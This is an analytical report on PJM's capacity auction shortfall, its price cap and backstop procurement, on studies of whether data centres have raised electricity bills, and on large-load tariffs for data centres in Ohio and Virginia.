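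Retirements also reduced the margin. Installed generating capacity in PJM's region fell by about 12,600 MW, from 198,727 MW for 2021/22 to 186,134 MW for 2025/26. Low capacity prices in the early 2020s gave owners little reason to keep old plants running. Coal capacity fell by another 2,941 MW in the latest auction, mostly because plants closed or switched to gas.

PJM has also raised its standard. The 14.7% reserve margin that now counts as a serious shortfall was PJM's target for 2021/22. The target has since risen to 20%, and PJM has changed how it accredits plants. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* links the accreditation changes to a shift in shortage risk towards winter, when cold weather can disable many plants at once. The old and new margins aren't strictly comparable, because PJM used a different conversion for older auctions,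 but the comparison shows that the shortage depends on a model as well as on the number of plants and customers.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rebuilt PJM's model and estimated in *Full of Cold Air* that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells its own energy model and shares its method only with subscribers, so the estimate deserves some caution. The underlying complaint is still reasonable, because PJM spends billions of dollars based on a model that outsiders have found hard to check.

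The latest shortfall would disappear if data centres had not grown, if the 12,600 MW had stayed open, or if the target were still 14.7%. In a market this tight, removing any one of several causes can bring the price down, so each can appear to account for most of the increase. The explanations are therefore compatible, but their effects cannot be added together. Data centres have the best claim to be the main cause of the recent change, because their demand has grown most since 2024 and is forecast to keep growing. The closures and the higher target also helped leave the market with little spare capacity to serve them.

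The New Jersey investigation, which the state legislature ordered in 2025, reaches a similar view. State of New Jersey calls data centres the primary driver of the present risk, but also finds that the auction can no longer secure enough capacity at the lowest cost. The auction worked when demand grew slowly and developers could build in response to a price. The investigators blame slow permits, prices that last only one year, and PJM's plans to change the auction, which leave investors unsure which rules will apply when their plants open.

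Recent auctions have added to the problem by leaving developers less time to build. PJM held the latest one only about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more. A developer who saw the price in July 2026 and ordered a gas turbine the next day would probably miss the delivery year.

New Jersey's investigators think investors may need longer commitments but warn that these would shift risk to customers. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Greene and Willey (2026) also blame the auction's dependence on short-term prices. They see the price spikes as a reason to repair competition rather than abandon it.

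### What the cap saved, and what it cost

The cap began as an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, after prices jumped in 2025/26. It covered two auctions, and PJM later extended it to two more with the support of the region's governors and FERC's approval. The minimum price, which was $177.24 in 2026/27, is meant to reassure investors that a glut won't wipe out their revenue.

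Monitoring Analytics estimated that the cap reduced the cost of the first two auctions by $13.1 billion. In PJM's simulation, the cap saves $13.3 billion in 2028/29 alone.

In PJM's simulation, the price without the cap would also have been $554.72 in most of the region, but PJM would have accepted only 77 MW more capacity (138,395 MW instead of 138,318 MW). Customers would have paid an extra $13.3 billion, or about $173 million for each additional megawatt. Those 77 MW were the only year-round offers PJM had turned down. With none left to buy, PJM's demand curve would have set the price rather than any seller's cost.

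This is strong evidence that the cap did little immediate harm, but weaker evidence about later years, because the simulation uses the offers that owners made while the cap was in force. PJM says it can't tell how owners would have behaved without the cap, and warns that a cap can reduce investment. But an uncapped price might not have been high enough to attract investment either. A single year at $555 falls short of $633, the lowest of Brattle's estimates of what an investor who expects prices to fall later would need. Investors also had little reason to expect the higher price to last, because governors had already intervened once.

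The cap removed useful information about location. Every area paid $325 under the cap, whereas in the simulation the price in the zone around Chicago reached $776.69, which was $222 more than elsewhere. That difference would be worth about $81,000 a year to the owner of each megawatt of new supply there, and it would give a data centre a reason to choose another part of the region.

A lower price also weakens the incentive to use less. A customer that can avoid one megawatt of capacity saves $118,625 a year at the capped price, compared with about $202,000 without the cap, provided its retail tariff passes the price on. Yet even the large price increase since 2024/25 has not attracted more demand response, in which customers are paid to cut their use. Measured before accreditation, they offered 9,321 MW in the 2024/25 auction and 7,714 MW in the latest one, a fall of 17% while the price rose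 elevenfold. Accreditation explains some of the early decline, because for two years PJM credited only about 70% to 75% of the cuts customers offered. By 2027/28 it credited over 90%, but offers still fell.

Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, quotes Julia Hoos of the research company Aurora Energy, who said the system was failing to bring in either new plants or demand response. She warned of "an intervention doom loop", in which each emergency measure makes investors more reluctant, so another is needed. The cap fits that description. It sensibly avoided paying existing plants an extra $13.3 billion for almost nothing, but it left PJM without a way to attract new ones. The next auction, due in December 2026 for 2029/30, is the last the cap covers.

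### The backstop purchase

PJM has responded by planning to buy new supply separately. Its rules require a special auction if three regular auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point short of the reserve target, but after two such shortfalls PJM decided not to wait for a third. The governors of its 13 states and the White House had called for action in January 2026, and in May PJM moved the purchase from 2027 to September 2026. The chair of its board said waiting would increase the risk to reliability, according to Acharya (2026), in *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*.

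Under the plan, PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new suppliers, at an average price of no more than $555 per MW-day. It would favour projects that can start soonest at the lowest cost. The initial target was 6,831 MW, the shortfall in the latest auction. To avoid buying capacity twice for the same customer, PJM would subtract new supply that data centres contract for privately and demand that large sites commit to cutting when the grid is short (PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement*, 2026).

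The main advantage is that the high price would apply only to new supply. At the maximum price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, whereas lifting the cap in the regular auction would have cost $13.3 billion for one year, nearly all of it for existing plants. The contracts would also give investors the lasting price they say they lack. But developers may learn to wait for the next special purchase instead of offering plants in the regular auction. The contracts would also be a long commitment to demand that may not last, costing about $21 billion over fifteen years if the full amount were bought at the maximum price.

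PJM wants large new customers to bear that cost, but it can't bill them directly. It would charge the companies that supply electricity to final customers, dividing the total between zones according to the growth in large loads. Under the latest proposal, PJM would measure that growth from the actual summer peak in 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29. State regulators would then decide whether a utility recovers its share from data centres or from all its customers. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM acknowledges the plan's success depends on the states protecting other customers.

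Monitoring Analytics wants to take data centres out of the regular auction. Those that didn't arrange their own supply would buy it in a dedicated auction, also under 15-year contracts. The firm's president, Joseph Bowring, argues in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that this is the only way for technology companies to keep the promise they made at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from higher prices. Under its proposal, data centres would no longer raise the price of existing capacity for others, as they still would under PJM's backstop, which charges them for new plants but leaves their demand in the regular auction.

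A separate auction for new data centres would be a choice about fairness more than efficiency. A megawatt of demand from an old factory uses as much capacity as a megawatt from a new data centre, and if both face the same price, both have the same reason to use less. A separate auction gives the factory a lower price because it was there first. The case for this is strongest while supply can't respond to higher prices, since charging the factory more then mainly enriches power plant owners.

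FERC accepted most of the backstop plan on September 29, 2026, but suspended it for five months, largely over how to divide the cost. PJM had meant to start taking offers the next day. It filed an amended version on October 29, with offers due between March 1 and March 28, 2027 and results on May 10 (PJM (2026)). The new version requires the companies that pay for the contracts to post collateral and to keep paying their share even if they leave PJM. It also removes an exemption for some city-owned utilities and co-operatives. FERC has separately rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large loads that don't bring new supply (Howland (2026)).

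The delay makes it harder to fill the gap on time. The 2028/29 delivery year starts in June 2028, about 13 months after PJM plans to announce the winners. Batteries, upgrades to existing plants and customers who agree to cut demand might be ready by then, but a new gas plant almost certainly would not be.

The gap may also be much smaller than it looked in July. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that utilities have since lowered their forecasts of large loads, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW. The maximum cost would then be about $128 million a year. If lower forecasts account for the whole reduction, they have removed about 6,600 MW of the demand behind the July auction, two years before it was due.

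A more accurate forecast would probably not have lowered the July auction price. In 2026/27, when reserves were slightly above target, the simulated price without a cap was already $388.57. With a shortfall of 630 MW, the price would almost certainly still have reached the $325 cap. To bring it down, PJM would have needed several thousand megawatts more supply or less demand.

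## Have data centres raised other customers' bills?

Besides capacity, a household's bill pays for energy, long-distance lines, local wires and storm repairs. New demand can raise some of these charges per unit and lower others. Studies published in 2026 differ on whether data centres have made electricity more expensive or cheaper. The evidence suggests that up to 2024 they had little effect on average retail rates in most states, or lowered them slightly. Since mid-2025, data centres have very probably raised bills in much of PJM.

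### When new demand lowers the average rate

A new data centre raises the wholesale price of energy, but it also helps to pay for plants and wires that the utility already has, so the fixed cost in each unit falls. Watten and colleagues derive the condition for the second effect to win. The average rate falls if a new unit costs less to supply than the current average:

e + k < A

Here e is the marginal cost of energy, k is the cost of any new capacity and A is the average rate, all per MWh. Their example uses a wholesale price of about $40 for e and an average retail rate of $120 for A, both from 2014 to 2016. An efficient gas plant has fixed costs of about $20/MWh. Adding 60% for the recent equipment shortage, then 15% for reserves, brings k to $37. Each additional MWh therefore costs $77 (e + k), well below the average rate.

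That figure leaves out new wires, and some recent estimates of the cost of a gas plant have more than doubled. At $3,000 per kilowatt, k would be about $45 for a plant that runs 90% of the time and is financed at 8% over 20 years. A $1 billion transmission line for a 1,000 MW data centre would add about $10. The total of $95 is still below $120, so the condition holds fairly easily as long as the price of other customers' power stays the same.

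Suppose a utility sells 10 million MWh a year at an average of $120/MWh, and a data centre adds 1 million MWh of demand. If the utility can supply the extra power for $77/MWh, its total cost rises from $1,200 million to $1,277 million, and the average rate falls to about $116/MWh.

Now suppose the utility buys all its power in a market that is short of plants, and the new demand raises the energy price from $40 to $45. The data centre's energy costs $45 million and its capacity $37 million. The utility also pays $5 more for each of the 10 million MWh it was already buying. Its total cost rises by $132 million, and the average rate rises to about $121. For such a utility, the condition becomes:

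e + k + (Q / q) × Δp < A

Q is existing sales, q is the new demand, Δp is the rise in the market price, and e is the price after that rise. Existing sales are ten times the new demand, so each $1 rise in the market price adds $10 to the cost of existing sales for every unit of new demand. A rise of about $3.90 would cancel the benefit.

Both examples assume the data centre pays the same rate as everyone else. If it paid $86, the average for US industrial customers in 2025, other customers' average rate would fall only to $119.10 in the first case and rise to $124.60 in the second.

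Kay and colleagues express the same trade-off as the share of the bill that has to be fixed cost for new demand to lower it:

s ≥ (1 + d) / (1 + d + η)

Here s is the fixed share, d is the proportional increase in demand, and η is the percentage by which supply grows when the wholesale price rises by 1%. When η is large, a modest fixed share is enough. In the median US region, the threshold is 56%, even if the data centre requires no new plants or wires. In many regions it is above 80%. Wires make up 42% of the cost of electricity, according to the American Public Power Association's figures, so a utility that buys all its power at the market price could easily fall below the threshold.

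The threshold is too strict for utilities that own their plants. Their customers pay the average running cost of those plants, which rises more slowly than the running cost of the last plant switched on. The formula also applies only to a fixed set of plants. Watten and colleagues argue that lasting demand leads companies to build more plants, which brings the wholesale price back down, and that studies of short-run price changes miss this. They are right about the long run, but customers may wait years for the price to fall because of delays in building plants and lines.

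### The effect on wholesale prices

Kay and colleagues modelled 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units in the lower 48 states. They estimated each unit's running cost from its fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance and pollution permits, then found the cheapest way to meet demand in each region and hour from 2021 to September 2025. They repeated the calculation without data centres' demand and used the difference between the two prices as their estimate of data centres' effect.

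Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. By late 2025, the increase was about $0.50 to $2/MWh. They estimated capacity for the roughly one-third of sites in the data that don't report it, and tried four patterns of use because nobody publishes data centres' hourly demand.

The regional differences are much larger. In the region that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, data centres added about $5/MWh, more than 10%. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres, they added less than $1, probably because companies there have built so many new plants. The largest national effect came in summer 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. Data centres added $1 to $5 that summer, because the extra plants needed to supply them burned expensive fuel.

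In one of the middle scenarios, data centres increased payments to power plants by $34.4 billion over the whole period. Fuel and other running costs account for $21.8 billion of this. The remaining $12.6 billion is extra margin for plant owners, which Kay and colleagues describe as a transfer from buyers. Only $5.6 billion of that margin arose in regions with competitive wholesale markets. Elsewhere, regulators base rates on the utility's costs, so customers don't pay the marginal price on every unit, and most of the other $7.0 billion should not reach their bills.

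The $5.6 billion is about $1.2 billion a year. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion to data centres in the latest capacity auction alone. Kay and colleagues leave out capacity payments and the cost of wires, so they miss the largest recent effect on PJM customers.

Kay and colleagues' energy estimates could be wrong in either direction. Their model produces too few price spikes, so it probably understates the effect in the tightest hours. Its average price is $39.99/MWh, compared with an actual $45.43 in the organised markets. But the model also holds trade between regions fixed. When they let power move freely across larger regions, the effect in Virginia and the Carolinas shrank substantially, while prices in some neighbouring regions rose. They also kept the same plants in the case without data centres, although lower prices might have led some owners to close theirs.

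Much of the cost depends on where data centres are located. Kay and colleagues calculated where computing would have taken place in 2024 and 2025 if the only aim had been to minimise the running cost of power plants. Texas would have had about 49% of it instead of 12%, and the Virginia region less than 1% instead of 39%. This would have saved roughly $50 million to $100 million a month. That estimate is an upper limit because the calculation leaves out limits on power lines, the cost of building elsewhere and the need to be near users.

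Studies of smaller areas also find that location matters. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) cites a comparison in which wholesale prices were up to 20% higher near data centres than more than 150 miles away. Some of that gap may have existed before the data centres, which tend to cluster near cities, where power lines are often congested.

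### Other reasons for rising rates

Wholesale energy is only part of a retail rate, and utilities have had many other reasons to charge more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a data set last updated in July, tracks these reasons. US rates rose by about 29% between 2019 and 2025, only 3% more than inflation. Nearly all of the increase above inflation came in 2025. Over the six years, residential rates rose by 33%, commercial rates by 26% and industrial rates by 27%, according to Utility Dive.

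Rate changes varied widely around the national average. After inflation, rates fell in 23 states and rose in 27, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. In California, spending related to wildfires adds roughly 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour. Rooftop solar adds up to 2.5 cents more, because its owners buy less from the utility and other customers have to cover more of the fixed costs. In Maine, recovery from the storms of early 2024 costs the average customer of the largest utility about $20 a month. Utilities nationwide have also been replacing old equipment. Their yearly investment in local wires grew by 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion.

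Gas prices explain much of the variation from year to year. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also points to the cheap gas, low interest rates and flat demand that held costs down in the 2010s but have faded or reversed since 2021.

States with growing demand have generally seen smaller price increases. Virginia and Texas added a lot of demand between 2019 and 2024 and had some of the smallest increases, while demand fell in California and New York and their rates rose sharply. Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota added large industrial and data-centre loads, and their inflation-adjusted rates fell. Millican and colleagues attribute this to cheap wind and solar power, which served the new demand for less than the average cost, and to fixed costs being spread over more electricity sales.

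LBNL and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the country as a whole. Most of the recent growth in utilities' costs came from wires, while new generation was fairly cheap. Much of the spending on wires went on replacing old equipment, which utilities would have had to do even without data centres, and new customers helped to pay for it. The researchers warn that the pattern may not last, and give PJM as an example.

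The pattern is also weak evidence that new demand affects prices, because high rates can drive customers away and low rates can attract them. In California, rooftop panels both reduce utilities' sales and raise their rates, so the state would fit the pattern even if new demand had no effect on prices.

### An estimate based on highways

Watten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data centres on electricity rates. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look as if they lowered rates. They may also choose states where utilities spend heavily and connect customers quickly, which would make data centres look as if they raised rates. The researchers therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that affects where data centres go but has no other link to electricity rates.

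The analysis first predicts each state's data-centre capacity from its population, economic output, residential electricity sales and the length of interstate highway planned for it in 1947. Planned highways are included because fibre-optic cables usually follow the highways, and data centres need to be near the cables. The second step tests whether states with more predicted capacity have lower residential electricity rates. The data cover 48 states from 2015 to 2024.

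Residential rates fell by about 0.4% for each 10% increase in data-centre capacity, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%. Effects on commercial and industrial rates were smaller. Watten and colleagues apply the main estimate to capacity growth between 2019 and 2024 and conclude that data centres lowered the average household's rate by 6%.

The 6% figure is hard to believe. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, a little more than double their consumption five years earlier, so their growth accounts for about 2.5% of sales. If that extra electricity had cost nothing to supply and data centres had paid the full average rate for it, the average would have fallen by only about 2.5%. In reality it cost something to supply, and data centres probably paid less than the average rate. Households could have gained more than other customers, and new plants may have lowered the cost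 of serving existing demand, but these effects would have to be very large to produce 6%. When Watten and colleagues used only the years from 2019 to 2024, the estimated effect was half as large. The same calculation then gives just under 3%, which is still close to the 2.5% limit.

The instrument is one source of doubt. Economists use a statistic called F to measure how well an instrument predicts its target, and a common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10. It is 7.9 for the main estimate and 21.6 for the estimate covering 2019 to 2024. Watten and colleagues use a test that remains valid with a weak instrument, and it still rules out an increase in rates. But the test is valid only if planned highways affect rates solely through data centres. Among states with similar populations and economies, those with more planned highway are probably larger and so more sparsely populated,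 which can change the cost of local wires. If highways are linked to rates in this or any other way, a weak instrument magnifies the resulting error.

A highway plan from 1947 also can't explain changes within a state over time, so the estimate relies on comparing states within each of 16 regions. Texas, California, Florida and New York are each their own region, so the plan provides almost no evidence about them. Virginia is compared only with the Carolinas.

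Watten and colleagues found smaller effects with simpler methods. When they followed each state over time without the instrument, the reduction was about a tenth as large. They found no effect when they compared year-to-year changes, and the margin of error was narrow. They suggest that the benefits take time to appear, but the results are equally consistent with an effect close to zero.

None of these methods would detect a cost that all states share. If data centres raised the price of gas or transformers across the country, the analysis would treat the increase as part of the national trend. Watten and colleagues expect the effect on gas to be small, because power for data centres accounted for only about 2% of US gas use in 2024. Costs that cross state lines are a greater concern. If data centres in one state raise wholesale prices in the next, the host state can look cheap by comparison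 even though customers in both states pay more. The researchers tested for this, but their instrument was too weak to show anything, with an F-statistic of only 0.7.

The study's data also end before June 2025, when PJM's first high capacity price took effect, so they cover a period when most regions had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues say that equipment shortages could reverse their result, and that utilities could also raise rates by building for demand that never arrives.

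Two of the three authors work for EPRI, which depends heavily on funding from electric utilities. Utilities earn more when demand grows, so they have an interest in showing that growth benefits households. The paper sets out its method, including the results that weaken its case, so readers can judge it on its merits. It gives good reason to doubt that data centres raised average residential rates across the country before 2025, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much data centres lowered those rates.

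### A subsidy is different from a price increase

Much of the public argument is about whether other customers subsidise data centres. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), Beer, Chan and colleagues at the consultancy E3 reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had done so in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication.

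E3 did two of the studies itself. One, for Virginia's legislature, found that data centres paid their share of the cost of generation, transmission and distribution under the state's rates. E3 also warned that rates can fall behind when demand grows quickly, because regulators update each customer group's share of costs only from time to time. The other study, which Amazon funded, looked at the company's data centres in four utilities' territories and found that a typical 100 MW site paid $3.4 million a year more than it cost to supply.

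This kind of comparison counts one site's bill but leaves out the higher price that everyone else may pay for power. In PJM's latest auction, utilities and other buyers needed more than 138,000 MW of capacity. If one more data centre raised the price by just seven cents per MW-day, other buyers would pay an extra $3.4 million a year, enough to cancel the surplus. A data centre can therefore cover all its own costs and still raise other customers' bills. Another site can't raise the price while it is at its cap, but there was no cap when PJM's capacity price first jumped. Beer and colleagues acknowledge the effect, and attribute about half of that jump to growth in demand, mainly from data centres.

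One study in the review, by Yue and Zeng of the Georgia Institute of Technology, did find that rates rose. It compared US counties before and after their first data centre opened, using data from 2010 to 2024. In counties that share a utility with few others, electricity prices rose by about 5% overall and by 3.6% for households. Elsewhere the results were weaker or statistically insignificant. Beer and colleagues object that the typical first site drew only 10 MW, and that developers may choose counties that were already growing. Both points are fair, but the second also applies to the state comparisons that favour data centres.

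This finding need not contradict the one from Watten and colleagues. A small utility that builds a substation or buys extra power for one large customer has few other customers to share the cost. A state average would hardly change, because it combines that utility with much larger ones.

New transmission lines can also spread costs to other customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 projects that connected data centres in seven PJM states in 2024, at a cost of $4.36 billion. Utilities described only six of them as having no cost to other customers. Most of the $4.36 billion is a construction cost that utilities recover over decades. Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose review had support from Google's charitable arm, are therefore wrong to write that customers paid the full amount in 2024. At 8% over 40 years, it comes to about $365 million a year, and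 data centres pay part of that through their own rates. Beer and colleagues note that the Union's figures may also leave out developers' direct contributions. Other customers do bear some of the cost, but it is much smaller than the recent increase in capacity costs.

### Comparing the estimates

The table shows the main estimates as changes to a monthly bill for 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost an average US household $173 in 2025. For wholesale costs, it assumes that utilities pass on the full amount and spread it evenly over every kilowatt-hour sold.

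| Estimate | Period | Costs included | Effect on monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, national | Late 2025 | Wholesale energy | +$0.50 to +$2 |
| Kay and colleagues, Virginia and the Carolinas | 2024–2025 | Wholesale energy | About +$5 |
| Watten and colleagues, average household | 2019–2024 | Whole retail rate | About −$10 (main estimate) or −$5 (using only 2019–2024 data) |
| Yue and Zeng, some counties | 2010–2024 | Whole retail rate | About +$6 |
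| PJM's market monitor | January–July 2026 | Capacity | About +$10 |
| Kay and colleagues, low and middle scenarios | By 2028 | Wholesale energy | +$5 to +$20 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Texas, all announced sites | By 2030 | Wholesale energy and new lines | About +$16 |

The national estimates from Kay and colleagues and Watten and colleagues are compatible. Data centres could have added a dollar or two to the energy part of the bill while taking more than that off the fixed part, provided existing plants and wires had room for them. The two teams disagree more about how quickly new supply can bring the wholesale price back down. Texas's experience before 2025 supports Watten and colleagues' view, while PJM's experience since then supports Kay and colleagues'.

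Kay and colleagues project that the grid will have much less spare capacity in 2028. They estimate that if developers complete every announced site and run it constantly, wholesale prices will be about 50% higher than they would be with no data centres, and there will be many hours when the available plants can't meet demand. A more moderate scenario, which leaves out 40% of the planned capacity, gives an increase of about 20%. Both increases are relative to a world without data centres, not to today's prices, which already include the effect of existing ones.

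The results also depend on what else gets built. The increase is larger if developers complete only part of the planned wind and solar capacity. It is about a tenth smaller by late 2028 if a quarter of the new plants were built only because of data centres. Kay and colleagues also estimated the effect on inflation in an earlier version of the study, and a related Dallas Fed article puts it at 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points a year by 2030. Beer and colleagues object that this estimate assumes wholesale costs make up half of a customer's bill and reach it immediately. Regulators usually take longer to pass costs on, and they may assign more of the cost to data centres, so households could pay less of the increase and pay it later.

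Storrow's *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (2026) suggests that 2025 may have been a turning point, when data centres began to grow faster than some regional grids could manage. Inflation-adjusted rates rose that year even in Texas and Virginia, where they had been falling. Millican and colleagues report that prices rose across much of the country in early 2026, particularly in PJM and the Southeast. Most of the Southeast has no capacity auction, so the problems with PJM's auction can't explain the increase there. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) finds that proposed data centres are already raising prices in PJM and adding to the shortage of grid equipment, before many of them have used any electricity.

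Within PJM, the effect on a household depends on whether its utility owns power plants. Beer and colleagues cite an analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates, which found that customers in Pennsylvania and Maryland, where many utilities buy their power in the market, faced some of the largest rate increases in the Northeast, partly because of capacity prices. Dominion, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Northern Virginia, owns plants, and its customers saw only a minor effect. Some households in Pennsylvania may therefore have paid more for the growth of data centres in Virginia than Dominion's own customers did.

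## Can special tariffs make data centres pay the costs they cause?

State regulators decide how a utility divides its costs among its customers, though they can't set the regional price of power. Several have approved a large-load tariff, which is a separate rate and contract for very large customers. A strict one makes a data centre pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. These tariffs are less effective at dividing the cost of shared power lines, and they barely affect wholesale prices.

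### How ordinary rates shift costs

All customers share one high-voltage network, so regulators divide its cost by formula, often according to each group's demand at certain peak hours. They check the result by subtracting the running costs assigned to a group from what it pays, then expressing the remainder as a return on the investment assigned to it. In the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), the customers who will form Dominion's new class of large, steady users produced a return of 3.01% on transmission, while the other customers in their old class produced 22.41%. The gap is an inexact measure of any subsidy, because the study behind these figures used a different formula from the one that sets Dominion's transmission rates, but it was wide enough that the commission told Dominion to propose alternatives.

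The formula noticeably affects bills. In July 2026 the commission approved an amended formula based on demand at 12 peaks. The amendment cut a proposed increase for the typical household from $2.90 to $0.94 a month, according to Utility Dive.

Under Texas's four-peak formula, a data centre that switches off at the four summer peaks pays almost nothing towards the shared network for a year. This is fair to the extent that switching off lets planners build less, but the lines near the site must still carry its full demand for the rest of the year. Utilities have also spread the cost of equipment that serves a single customer across all their customers. Until the July order, all of Dominion's customers shared the cost of substations built for data centres, as E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* reports.

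Special prices can also shift costs onto other customers. Two of Dominion's rate schedules let large customers pay the wholesale market price for generation instead of the standard rate. If the standard rate is $60/MWh and the market price is $45, a customer using a constant 100 MW saves about $13 million a year. Other customers lose nothing if Dominion would have bought that power in the market anyway, but if it has its own plants to serve the large customer, they have to cover more of those plants' fixed costs. The commission set no cap on these schedules, but told Dominion to keep participation below its shortfall in power and capacity.

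The last route is the stranded asset, and most of the clauses in a large-load tariff deal with this risk.

### The clauses, one by one

Ohio's utility commission approved AEP Ohio's tariff in July 2025, and Virginia's commission approved Dominion's tariff that November. The table draws on both orders, and Walmart (2025) filed the Ohio one as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. Load factor is a customer's average demand as a share of its maximum demand.

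| Clause | AEP Ohio | Dominion (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centres above 25 MW | Any customer of 25 MW or more with a load factor of at least 75% |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted power, for wires | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years to reach full demand, then 8 more | 14 years, including up to 4 to reach full demand |
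| Collateral | Half the contract's minimum charges, unless the customer's credit rating is high | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit |
| Leaving early | Allowed 5 years after reaching full demand, for at least 3 years' minimum charges | All the minimum charges left on the contract |
| Reducing the contract | Up to 25%, if another data centre takes it over | Up to 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it over |

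A separate customer class lets regulators see the costs data centres cause and what they pay. When data centres share a class with paper mills, regulators see only the class's average costs.

The **minimum payment** matters most when a customer reserves more capacity than it needs. Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 MW but uses 50 MW, and the utility's wires charge of $10 per kilowatt per month exactly covers the cost of the capacity it set aside. AEP Ohio's formula would bill the data centre for at least 82.5 MW.

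| Terms | Power billed | Yearly wires charge | Cost left to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 50 MW | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| AEP Ohio's minimum | 82.5 MW | $9.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Dominion's minimum | 85 MW | $10.2 million | $1.8 million |

The minimum charge adds nothing to the bill of a customer that uses the capacity it reserved. A data centre with an accurate forecast therefore pays the same rates as any other large customer, and the Ohio commission relied on this when it rejected the complaint that the terms were onerous. A developer that requests 50 MW more than it needs pays an extra $3.9 million a year.

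The drawback is that a data centre using less than the minimum it must pay for saves nothing on its charges for wires by cutting further, even when the grid is short of power. *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, criticises the tariff terms for this reason.

Dominion sets a lower minimum for generation. That makes some sense, because a utility can use or sell spare power elsewhere but can't move a substation. The generation minimum also applies to new customers that buy their power from a competing supplier. The commission reasoned that Dominion must plan power plants for these customers because they may come back. American Affairs objects that they would pay twice for generation, which would protect Dominion from competition.

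**Contract length and exit fees** limit the loss if a customer leaves. In the example, a data centre on AEP Ohio's terms could take four years to reach full demand, stay five more, and then leave by paying a fee of about $30 million. If the utility had built a $100 million line for it, financed like a mortgage at 8% over 40 years, the utility would still owe about $95 million. Other customers would have to cover the remaining $65 million unless someone else needed the line. On Dominion's terms, the same customer would owe five years of minimum charges, which come to $51 million for wires plus an amount for generation. Both fees leave a substantial loss because the contracts are much shorter than the life of the equipment.

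**Collateral** lets the utility collect the exit fee even if the company goes bankrupt. Many data centres belong to small companies set up for one project, so their contracts are worth little without a guarantee. Dominion's rule requires $150 million for a 100 MW site, or as little as $45 million if the company has strong credit, and releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year. In Ohio, a financial sponsor can provide the collateral if it also signs the contract.

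**Up-front payment** removes the risk for the equipment it covers. AEP Ohio charges a developer the full construction cost only if it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year. Virginia's July 2026 order instead requires data centres to pay in advance for the substations and lines that connect them directly. The commission gave Dominion 90 days to file the detailed policy.

Utilities often resist such payments because they earn no return on money a customer provides. Minimum payments suit them better, because the equipment stays in the rate base and the customer guarantees the revenue. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that AEP told investors contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. Households also gain from the minimums if the revenue covers costs they would otherwise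 pay.

### Do the guaranteed payments cover the cost?

Higgins, the data centre industry's witness in the Ohio case, estimated that 6,407 MW of new data centres with a 60% minimum would pay at least $2.1 billion in present value over eight years. The new transmission line they needed would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years. On those figures, even the weaker terms that the industry preferred would more than cover the line's cost.

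AEP Ohio replied that Higgins had counted only one line, while its engineers expected to need three once demand in central Ohio reached 14,500 MW. At the same cost per line, three would cost $3.6 billion. Raising Higgins's minimum from 60% to 85% would increase the guaranteed revenue to about $3.0 billion. Ohio's adopted terms would therefore nearly cover three lines over eight years, and would fully cover them if most data centres stayed a few years longer. This estimate is rough because it holds rates constant and leaves out local upgrades.

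Each side's result depends on how many lines the utility would have to build, and AEP Ohio gave little evidence on that. Sidecat, one of the companies that opposed the tariff, complained that the utility had produced only a one-page summary of its studies. The commission considered that enough to show a shortage of transmission.

### What AEP Ohio's queue shows

As described earlier, AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13.0 GW at the study stage and to 5.6 GW at signing.

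Most of the first drop probably came from the commitment that followed the study fee. The fee itself, between $10,000 and $100,000, was too small to deter a project that costs billions. But developers also had to show that they controlled the site, and they knew that the study would lead within months to a contract with years of minimum payments. They had 60 days to sign it. A developer who missed a deadline lost its place in line, according to the law firm Vorys.

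Some requests may also have been out of date. AEP Ohio stopped signing contracts with new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023, so developers may have waited more than two years and found sites elsewhere. Knowledge Problem describes the result as a chilling effect on investment from strict terms, which regulators set when nobody could reliably estimate the probability of different levels of future demand.

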